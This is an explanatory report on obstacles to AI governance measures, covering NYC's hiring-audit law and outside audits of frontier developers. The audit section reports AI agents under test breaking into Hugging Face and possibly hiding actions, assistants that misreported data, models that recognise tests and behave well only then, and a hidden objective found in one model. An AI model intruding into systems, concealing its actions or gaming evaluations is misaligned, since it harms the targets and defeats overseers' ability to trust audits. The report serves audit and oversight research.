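# Obstacles to Introducing AI Governance Measures: Audits, Compute Rules, Regulators, Liability and Safety Funding

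## The five measures and the three kinds of obstacle

AI governance consists of the laws, public bodies and private arrangements through which societies try to steer how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate since 2023 has concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, though each law defines them differently. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license advanced systems, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023). More than three years later, legislators in the United States and Europe were still arguing over most of these ideas. Five measures recur in the proposals: independent audits, rules based on computing power, new regulatory bodies, liability for harm, and required spending on safety.

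### What the measures require

A third-party audit is an examination of a developer's models or practices by an outside body, against a stated standard or question. The duty to have an audit done usually falls on the company that builds the model, though a law can place it on a business that only uses one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to see non-public material such as training processes and governance records. They want audits to cover four groups of risk: deliberate misuse, for instance in cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the model; theft of models or user data; and social harms such as addiction to AI. They argue that publishing more documents would not be an adequate substitute, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret.

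Compute rules regulate AI through the computing power it needs. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to the developer. Thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Other compute rules apply to sellers. A chip maker may need an export licence, and a know-your-customer rule requires a cloud company to identify the customers who rent its machines and to report some of them. Compute rules are meant to help governments learn about dangerous models in time and to keep those models from hostile states and criminal groups.

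A new regulatory body would write rules for developers, collect information from them and punish breaches. In stronger versions, it would also decide who may build or release a model. Senator Lindsey Graham told the Altman hearing that he wanted "an agency that issues a license and can take it away", according to Stanford HAI. A legislature would have to create the body, fund it and give it powers before it could regulate any company. The body is meant to catch harms that no existing agency is responsible for or has the skill to recognise.

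Liability rules let someone harmed by an AI system sue the developer, or the business that deployed the system, for damages. Under negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care; strict liability removes that requirement. Damages compensate the victim, but supporters mostly hope that the prospect of paying them will make companies careful beforehand. That incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds everything a company owns; lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

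Under a safety spending requirement, a developer must devote a minimum amount, such as a fixed share of its research budget or computing power, to making its models safe. A variant is a levy that funds safety research outside the company. Without such a measure, a company that spends on safety while its rivals spend on capability may fall behind, so each has reason to spend less on safety than they might all prefer.

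### Political, legal and technical obstacles

Many proposals for these measures have failed, for quite different reasons. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) deliberately set politics aside and asked whether a rule could work once a government had adopted it. An account of real attempts also has to cover the politics.

An obstacle is political when people whose agreement is needed withhold it. Political obstacles include votes, lobbying and rivalry between governments. When the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, tried to restrict television advertising to children in the late 1970s, Congress let the agency's funding lapse. Guha and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that Congress would now give the agency the power and money to audit AI.

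An obstacle is legal when the body that wants to act lacks the authority, when a constitution forbids the rule, or when the rule conflicts with another law. In 2021, for example, an executive order required US agencies to look for racial disparities in their programmes, a task that requires data on race. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars those agencies from keeping more personal data than they need. According to Guha and colleagues, 21 of 25 agencies reported data problems that hindered the assessments.

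An obstacle is technical when nobody can yet measure or do what a rule requires. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels according to how much confidence each audit justifies, and at the highest level an auditor could rule out any material deception by the company. They judge the top two levels to be out of reach for now, both technically and organisationally, so no auditor could currently meet a law that required them.

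A shortage of staff can be more than one kind of obstacle. It is technical when an agency cannot find people able to do the work and political when the legislature refuses to pay for them, and often it is some of both. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Guha and colleagues.

### How a rule can fail after adoption

Guha and colleagues examined four regimes that dominated American proposals at the time. The table lists the duty each regime creates and the difficulties they found with it.

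| Regime | Duty | Applies before release? | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information about a system | No | Developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer; readers may be unable to act on what they learn |
| Registration | Give information about a system to the government | Yes | Size or compute may not track danger; officials must verify what developers file |
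| Licensing | Meet set criteria before building or releasing a system | Yes | Nobody knows every use of a general-purpose model in advance; an update may need fresh approval |
| Auditing | Have an auditor verify compliance with rules or standards | No | Few agreed standards exist; auditors may depend on the company that pays them |

These regimes overlap with the five measures but do not match them exactly. Registration and licensing are jobs for a regulator, and a compute threshold is one way to decide which models they cover. The boundaries also shift in practice. For example, an audit works as a licence if officials must review it before a model's release.

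The article's title borrows from the "alignment problem" in AI research, the worry that a system will pursue something other than what its designers wanted. Rules can also fail to achieve what their designers wanted. Guha and colleagues use the terms regulatory mismatch and vertical misalignment for cases where companies comply and the harm continues. One of their examples is differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to data so that nobody can identify an individual. Two settings, epsilon and delta, control the strength of the protection, and larger values make it weaker. If a law required differential privacy but didn't specify the settings, a company could comply while choosing values so large that the noise protected no one.

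Guha and colleagues see a similar danger in compute thresholds. Better training methods can give a small model abilities that once took a large one, and developers can improve a model after training by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software. A count of training operations doesn't reflect either change. In their bioweapons example, they compared chatbot answers about pandemic viruses with Wikipedia's, found them much alike, and suggested that tighter control of laboratories might do more good than limits on language models. The chatbots dated from 2023, so their answers are weak evidence about the models of 2026. But the comparison still raises the question of how much a restriction on AI reduces a danger that also has other sources.

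A rule can also achieve its goal but harm something else that people value. Guha and colleagues call this value conflict, or horizontal misalignment. For example, adding noise to a data set to protect individuals' privacy also makes racial disparities harder to detect. Licensing puts safety in conflict with competition, because large companies can afford an application more easily than small ones, and with openness, because outside researchers can't find flaws in a model they can't access. A law that promises privacy, fairness, accuracy and explanation leaves someone else to decide which to favor when they conflict.

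The last obstacle is feasibility, which the article divides into technical and institutional feasibility. A rule is technically feasible if engineers have an agreed way to do what it requires. A duty to explain every decision of an AI system is hard to meet because explanation methods work poorly on the most advanced systems, researchers disagree about which method is right, and some methods make the system less accurate. Institutional feasibility depends on whether the government can run the scheme. American law, for example, requires the sponsors of clinical trials to post their results in a federal database, but one study of a sample of trials found almost 55% in violation. Fines for late reporting can run to thousands of dollars, yet Guha and colleagues note that officials avoided punishing anyone. The way private inspectors are paid can also be a problem. In a randomised trial in India,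 environmental auditors reported more truthfully when the companies they inspected did not pay them.

Guha and colleagues favour two modest steps, incident reporting and third-party auditing under government oversight. Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about specified safety failures within a set time, as aviation and medical-device regulators already require. Both steps would give officials information they now lack without requiring a large new staff. The group advises against a single AI "super-regulator" because at least eight US agencies already oversee AI in their own fields, and a new regulator would have to absorb or coordinate with them. The ranking is sensible on its own terms, but it leaves out politics, so it doesn't show which step a legislature would actually take.

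### Statutes, orders and promises

The same measure can take forms of very different strength. A statute, a law passed by a legislature, can create new duties for private companies and penalties for breaking them. It lasts until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. In the United States, both houses of Congress must pass a federal statute and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each house override a veto. States also pass statutes, but a federal statute can override them, which is called preemption.

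An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It is quick because it needs no vote, but the president can use only powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already grants (the latter are called statutory authority). The next president can cancel an order by signing a new one. President Biden signed a long order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

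A voluntary commitment is weaker still, because in general no authority can fine a company merely for changing its mind. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord of this kind on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Missing those dates would not break any law, but the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

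In the European Union, a "regulation" is a kind of law that applies directly in all 27 member states. The AI Act of 2024 is a regulation. A "directive" sets a result that the member states must achieve, and each must then pass a national law to achieve it. This takes longer and can leave companies with somewhat different rules in different countries.

### Feasible first

Advocates of AI rules seldom say which rules should come first. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) analyzed five American proposals from a company, civil society groups, academics, a state legislature and members of Congress. They had to leave out the question of when to act because the proposals rarely discussed the order of measures. They also found that several proposals relied on the same assumptions, such as a supply of people with AI skills, and warned that a false assumption could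 make a whole framework fail.

Order matters because some measures need others. A licensing scheme, for example, needs an agency and agreed criteria before anyone can apply for a licence, and Stanford HAI expected those to take months, if not years, to set up. A measure is "feasible first" if it passes four tests:

1. Can a government adopt it, given who would have to agree?
2. Does the legal authority for it already exist, or does the act of adopting it create that authority?
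3. Can someone check compliance today, with methods that exist?
4. Does it work without another measure already in place?

The December promise to hire auditors shows that a measure can do well on some tests and badly on others. It needed no vote and no new legal power. It is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but much harder to check whether the audit is any good. The promise does worst on the fourth test because the auditors are due before the control standards they would presumably apply.

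A measure that passes all four tests is a practical place to start, but the tests don't measure how much harm it would prevent. A weak rule can pass easily, and a valuable rule that fails today could pass in two years if the standard or agency it needs exists by then.

The evidence comes from ten attempts to introduce these measures. The two on audits are New York City's law on hiring software and outside audits of the leading AI developers. The two on computing power are the European Union's compute threshold and American efforts to track chips and cloud customers. Three more combine several measures or concern who should enforce them: California's rejected safety bill and its successor, the 2026 bills in Congress, and the search for an American AI regulator. The two on liability are the EU's withdrawn directive and the American record of lawsuits and insurance, and the last covers proposals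 for minimum spending on safety. Together they cover all five measures, and each has left a public record of the obstacles it met. Most are American or European, so they are a poor guide to countries such as China, where legislatures and courts work differently.

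## New York City's law requiring audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, according to Wright and colleagues (2024) in *Null Compliance*. The City Council had passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then wrote detailed rules, held two rounds of public comment and postponed the start twice. The law overcame the political obstacles, though with a narrower scope, and most of its problems since then have concerned whether it works.

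### What the law requires

The law covers automated employment decision tools, which use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. Software that only invites people to apply or scans a résumé bank falls outside the law, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

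The law applies to the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, though most lease it from a vendor. As Wright and colleagues point out, a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. A vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer remains responsible for it. An auditor with no financial stake in the company or the outcome must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the employer must also give candidates at least ten days' notice that it will use the tool. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer must provide one only if another law, such as disability law, requires it.

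Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and they can build up daily. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits, so an employer can publish a terrible result and keep using the tool without breaking the law, though other discrimination laws still apply. The law's supporters expected publicity to lead applicants to avoid employers with biased tools and employers to buy fairer ones.

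### Calculating the impact ratio

Suppose a program screens 700 applicants for a job and sends some of them on to an interview. The figures here are invented.

| Group | Applicants | Sent to interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 120 / 400 = 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 = 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 66 | 66 / 300 = 0.22 | 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool moves forward. Under the final rule from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), the auditor calculates the impact ratio by dividing each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

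A ratio of 0.73 does not meet the four-fifths rule used by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights laws. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Here, 80% of the highest rate (0.30) is 0.24, so the tool would have had to select 72 women to meet the rule. The EEOC calls it a rule of thumb, and a low ratio is a reason to investigate rather than proof of discrimination.

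When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. But an employer may interview only the top tenth. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1.0, even if nearly everyone in the top tenth is a man.

Another gap is that the auditor has to report how many applicants didn't state their race or sex but leaves them out of the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) works out how much this could matter by assigning all of these applicants to one group, then calculating that group's selection rate if the tool had rejected all of them and if it had selected all of them. If the example included another 100 applicants of unknown sex and all were women, the women's rate could be anywhere from 66/400 to 166/400. With the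 men's rate fixed at 0.30, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.38.

Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, but 83% of the 116 bias audits they found up to early November 2024 lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Of the ratios for which they could calculate a range, 70% had a lower end below 0.8. On the milder assumption that the applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28%.

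The ratio also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, and auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which mostly affects Indigenous applicants. It doesn't show whether the tool picks good workers, or whether human recruiters would have been fairer. The data need not come from the employer that publishes the audit, because auditors may pool records from many employers that use the same tool, or use "test data" if there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in which a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores, so the audit couldn't measure how the tool treats real people.

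### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audit reports and notices the way a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct any errors. Across 391 employers, they confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 267 of the employers were advertising jobs in New York at the time, and they had posted 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

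The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The researchers drew it from a pool that included employers already known to have published an audit, which if anything raised the count. But the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

A rate of 5% doesn't prove that most employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool "substantially assists" a decision and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. Two employers can use the same program and have different duties because one gives the score less weight. An employer with no report might not use such software, might have concluded that the law doesn't apply, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance"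 for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The published results may also look better than those of the market as a whole. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. Wright and colleagues think lawyers may be advising this, because a low published ratio could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant sue, and such a case could cost far more than the city's fines. The law offers no protection from such suits (a safe harbour) to employers that publish their results.

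In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, which seems to contradict the figure of nine. Much of the difference probably comes from what was counted, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The state auditors re-examined 32 companies whose published bias audits the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, but the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting carries out such bias audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned the quality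 of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. Department staff had a formal enforcement workbook and could ask the city's technology office for help, but they used neither when judging possible violations.

All 32 companies in the re-examination had published something, so it gives no estimate of violations among companies that published nothing, which presumably include the worst cases.

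The state auditors also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's public information line. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Hoodline (2026) reported that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in the whole period. Even if every call had reached the department, it might not have received many more complaints, because rejected applicants often have no way of knowing that software was involved.

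The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that, with limited resources, it mainly followed up complaints. The lack of evidence is a weak defense when so few complaints could get through. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints and closer review of bias audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the possible violations the state auditors had flagged.

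Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. Levine has stressed enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A City Council bill from spring 2026 would create an office for AI complaints with its own online portal. These changes could make violations easier to find, but they don't change which tools the law covers or who decides whether a tool is covered.

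### Which faults better drafting could fix

The law's narrow definition would be easy to redraft. The original proposal covered most automated hiring tools, but the final version covers only those that substantially assist or replace human decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that traces the definition partly to industry lobbying. Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. The obstacle to that change is political, since employers would probably resist it again.

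The same change would remove most of employers' discretion, because they could no longer escape the law by describing their hiring process differently. Officials would still have to find out who uses the software. Audits of frontier developers hardly face this problem, since there are so few such companies. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. Officials could then at least see when an employer that filed last year has filed nothing this year. The researchers found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could locate 2024 successors for only 13 of them.

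Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's office concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed and that the department rarely uses it. If the Comptroller is right, changing the law's wording matters less than the department's staffing and willingness to enforce it. The council could still order the department to check a random sample of employers each year, or let applicants sue, which the present law doesn't allow.

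The way auditors are paid is harder to fix. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the company, but the employer still chooses and pays them, which gives them a reason to keep the employer happy. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declares whether tools "passed" its standards, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Clients may have kept failed audits private, so this doesn't prove bias. A redrafted law could have the city assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. The Indian trial of environmental auditors supports this change.

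Some of the trouble is technical. The law defined the impact ratio but not an adequate audit, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, pointed out in comments published by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The final rules still largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). A legislature could adopt a standard for these decisions once a good one exists, but missing data would be harder to address because many employers don't record applicants' race and sex.

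### The case for the law

Before 2023 the public had almost no figures on how hiring software treated different groups. By late 2024 Gerchick and colleagues could collect 116 audits by 11 auditing organisations. They could expose the random test scores and missing data only because the law required employers to publish audit results. A first law on a new subject was likely to have gaps, and other legislatures can now see some of them in New York's.

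Wright and colleagues criticize the law but also defend it. They think it is most likely to help by making employers pause, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. Some employers have stopped using the tools even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. Avoiding the tools protects applicants from biased software, but applicants benefit overall only if the recruiters who replace it are less biased, and the law produces no data on recruiters.

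Connecticut has since borrowed from the law but doesn't require bias audits. Its 2026 statute will require employers to tell applicants and staff about automated tools from October 2027, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts hearing a discrimination claim may consider whether the employer tested for bias, so testing can help a Connecticut employer defend itself. Publishing an audit in New York mostly adds to an employer's legal risk.

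## Outside audits of the leading AI developers

The main difficulty for an auditor of a frontier developer is seeing enough of what happens inside the company. The developer holds most of the relevant material and usually shares it under a private contract. Brundage and colleagues point out that this gives the company considerable influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

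### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the incident. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, another research group. Theirs was the only external investigation, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

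The results appeared in late August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR and OpenAI had agreed beforehand on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were any good. An audit of OpenAI's safety practices would need to answer most of those questions.

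The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited it back twice. The extra visits greatly changed the evidence. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main communication channel. The transcripts included the agents' unedited written reasoning. The team also received the agents' messages to one another and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

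The METR team could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team had only records of what had already happened, so they could not replay a situation with one detail changed to see whether the model acted differently.

From those records, the researchers could establish that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could also reconstruct the order of events and quote the reasons agents gave. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. Based on the results, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel. They could not rule out that agents had altered some of the records.

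A bigger weakness is that people did not read most of the evidence. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the team gave much of the analysis to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. One assistant overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The assistants also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The researchers did not catch the assistants lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. The report is therefore probably more reliable on how many agents took part than on why they did.

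OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than a hundred. METR was free to describe the terms of the engagement, and it stated that the report noted any other removal important to its conclusions, though readers cannot verify this.

One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after a crash. Crash investigators don't need the airline's permission, but no such power applied here. California's safety law did not even oblige OpenAI to report the break-in, because it defines a reportable incident narrowly, as Goyal and colleagues note. METR wants later investigations to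 trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and to judge the developer's fixes. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### How much access an auditor needs

Companies resist giving auditors access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data, while auditors usually ask for as much as they can get. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of access. They also varied the amount of data an auditor can collect from the model and the computing power available to analyse it, two resources that people tend to leave out of this debate.

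The researchers used a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task, in place of a human auditor. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. The last layer produces the answer, and the ones in between are called hidden layers. With the least access, the probe received only the model's answers. The next level added the model's numerical confidence, and further levels added hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries put to the model, and compute meant the probe's size in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained probes at each combination of access, data and compute, and ran each combination 64 times.

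The first task resembles a New York bias audit. The probe had to estimate a model's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

If a model gives men an average score of 0.30 and women 0.22, the gap is 0.08. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data to have gaps of different sizes, and measured how far the probe's estimates were from the true gaps.

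In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's answer to a different query. The researchers made the swap hard to spot by choosing a similar input that the model classified the opposite way with about the same confidence. The probe had to tell swapped answers from honest ones across 1,500 small models.

The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Most of the work used the models' replies to true-or-false questions, given under a hidden instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

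For the second and third tasks, the score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Task | More queries | Larger probe | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 |
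| Swapped answers | Help up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes | Raises the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| Lies | Add 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less |

The fairness result makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little to gain from looking inside. Swapped answers are harder to detect from outputs because a bare yes or no doesn't show which input produced it. A probe that saw only predictions scored 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. The hidden layer closest to the input added 0.05 after the middle layer had added almost nothing, probably because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose.

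Goyal and colleagues call two resources "fungible" when an auditor can trade one for the other and get an equally good audit. Lie detection came close to this. The probe scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. So a company that refuses to expose a model's internals could offer many more queries instead, with only a small loss of accuracy. The trade-off depends on the model, however. Full access improved the score by 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, so a legal minimum based on tests of one model could be wrong for another.

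The high scores also depended on the kind of lie. The researchers tested probes trained on instructed lies against other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from someone who has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie the score was close to chance. Extra data often made the scores slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned more about the instruction to lie than about lying. An auditor doesn't know beforehand what kind of deception to look for, so 0.67 is the more relevant score.

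These were small simulated audits. The models in the first two tasks took five numbers as input, and the dishonest developer followed a fixed procedure, while a real one could adapt. The researchers also knew the right answers, which they needed to train and score the probes. Other methods might do better with the same resources, so the scores are minimums. The experiment left out documents, logs and staff interviews, which METR relied on at OpenAI. The experiment supports matching access to the purpose of an audit, but a legislature can't use its scores to decide how much access to require from a frontier developer.

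### The proposal for frontier audits

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the company as a whole. They argue that tests of a single model can mislead, because danger also comes from weak security, poor management decisions, or models that the company uses internally and never releases. Auditors would check the company's safety claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and industry best practice.

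Their four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. They describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend it for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on what the company says and considers risks across the organisation. The Hugging Face investigators saw a lot of non-public material, but they studied only one incident and OpenAI supplied all their data, so it is not clear that their work would reach the second level.

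To protect a company's secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that nobody outside the company may read. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that saw them could prepare its model for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an audit research institute founded by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google couldn't see. The method combined restrictions on what the code could reveal with hardware that proves which software is running, but it still required some trust in Google.

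The safeguards for independence address problems that New York left unresolved. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the company. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A separate body, modelled on the one that supervises the accountants of American public companies, would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The company could correct factual errors in a draft audit report but not influence its conclusions.

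Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a rule requiring more audits. That is a reason to scrutinise the case for mandatory audits, though the authors also want others to inspect their work.

### Technical obstacles

There is no agreed standard for what a frontier developer must do to pass an outside audit. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has published guidance for new outside evaluators, but it deals mainly with automated tests of what a model can do. Such a test might show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but not whether the company's precautions are adequate, which requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Test scores are also hard to compare when testers run models with different settings or score the answers differently, a problem that UK AISI,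 Britain's AI Security Institute, lists among the network's themes. Members are still working out how to test a complete product, with its software and tools, rather than the model alone.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. A full audit takes expertise in AI evaluation, computer security and corporate governance, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia because few have all three. They also warn that rushing to create more auditors could lower the quality. AI can do some of the reading, as it did for METR, but the auditor then has to check the AI's work. At OpenAI, the researchers could only partly do this.

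Audits also go out of date. A developer can change the model, the software around it or its safety filters at any time, and people start using it in new ways. Brundage and colleagues expect some conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. New York lets a bias audit stand for a year, which would be far too long for these audits. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would thoroughly review slow-changing matters such as governance from time to time, and a new release or serious incident would trigger another review. Software would monitor the rest continuously. Most of this would require permanent access to the company.

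The hardest obstacle may be that models can recognise tests. Goyal and colleagues cite 2025 research by Needham and others, which found that large language models often detect when they are being evaluated. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass an audit and still cause harm in use. A clean result could therefore mean either that the model generally behaves well or that it recognised the test, and more tests of the same kind won't show which. Keeping the questions secret from the developer, as in the Gemini pilot, prevents the developer from training on them, but the model could still recognise them as a test.

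Looking inside the model might help. Goyal and colleagues mention test recognition as one reason to study manipulated evidence, and access to hidden layers was decisive in their experiment. But their probe was used to detect a developer swapping answers, which is a simpler kind of deception than a model changing its own conduct. They also cite a 2025 exercise in which a team of auditors with access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) and training data found a hidden objective in it, while a team that could only send the model queries did not. Records of ordinary use are another source of evidence, because nobody staged the situations in them. The developer holds both kinds of evidence.

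### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI offered to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

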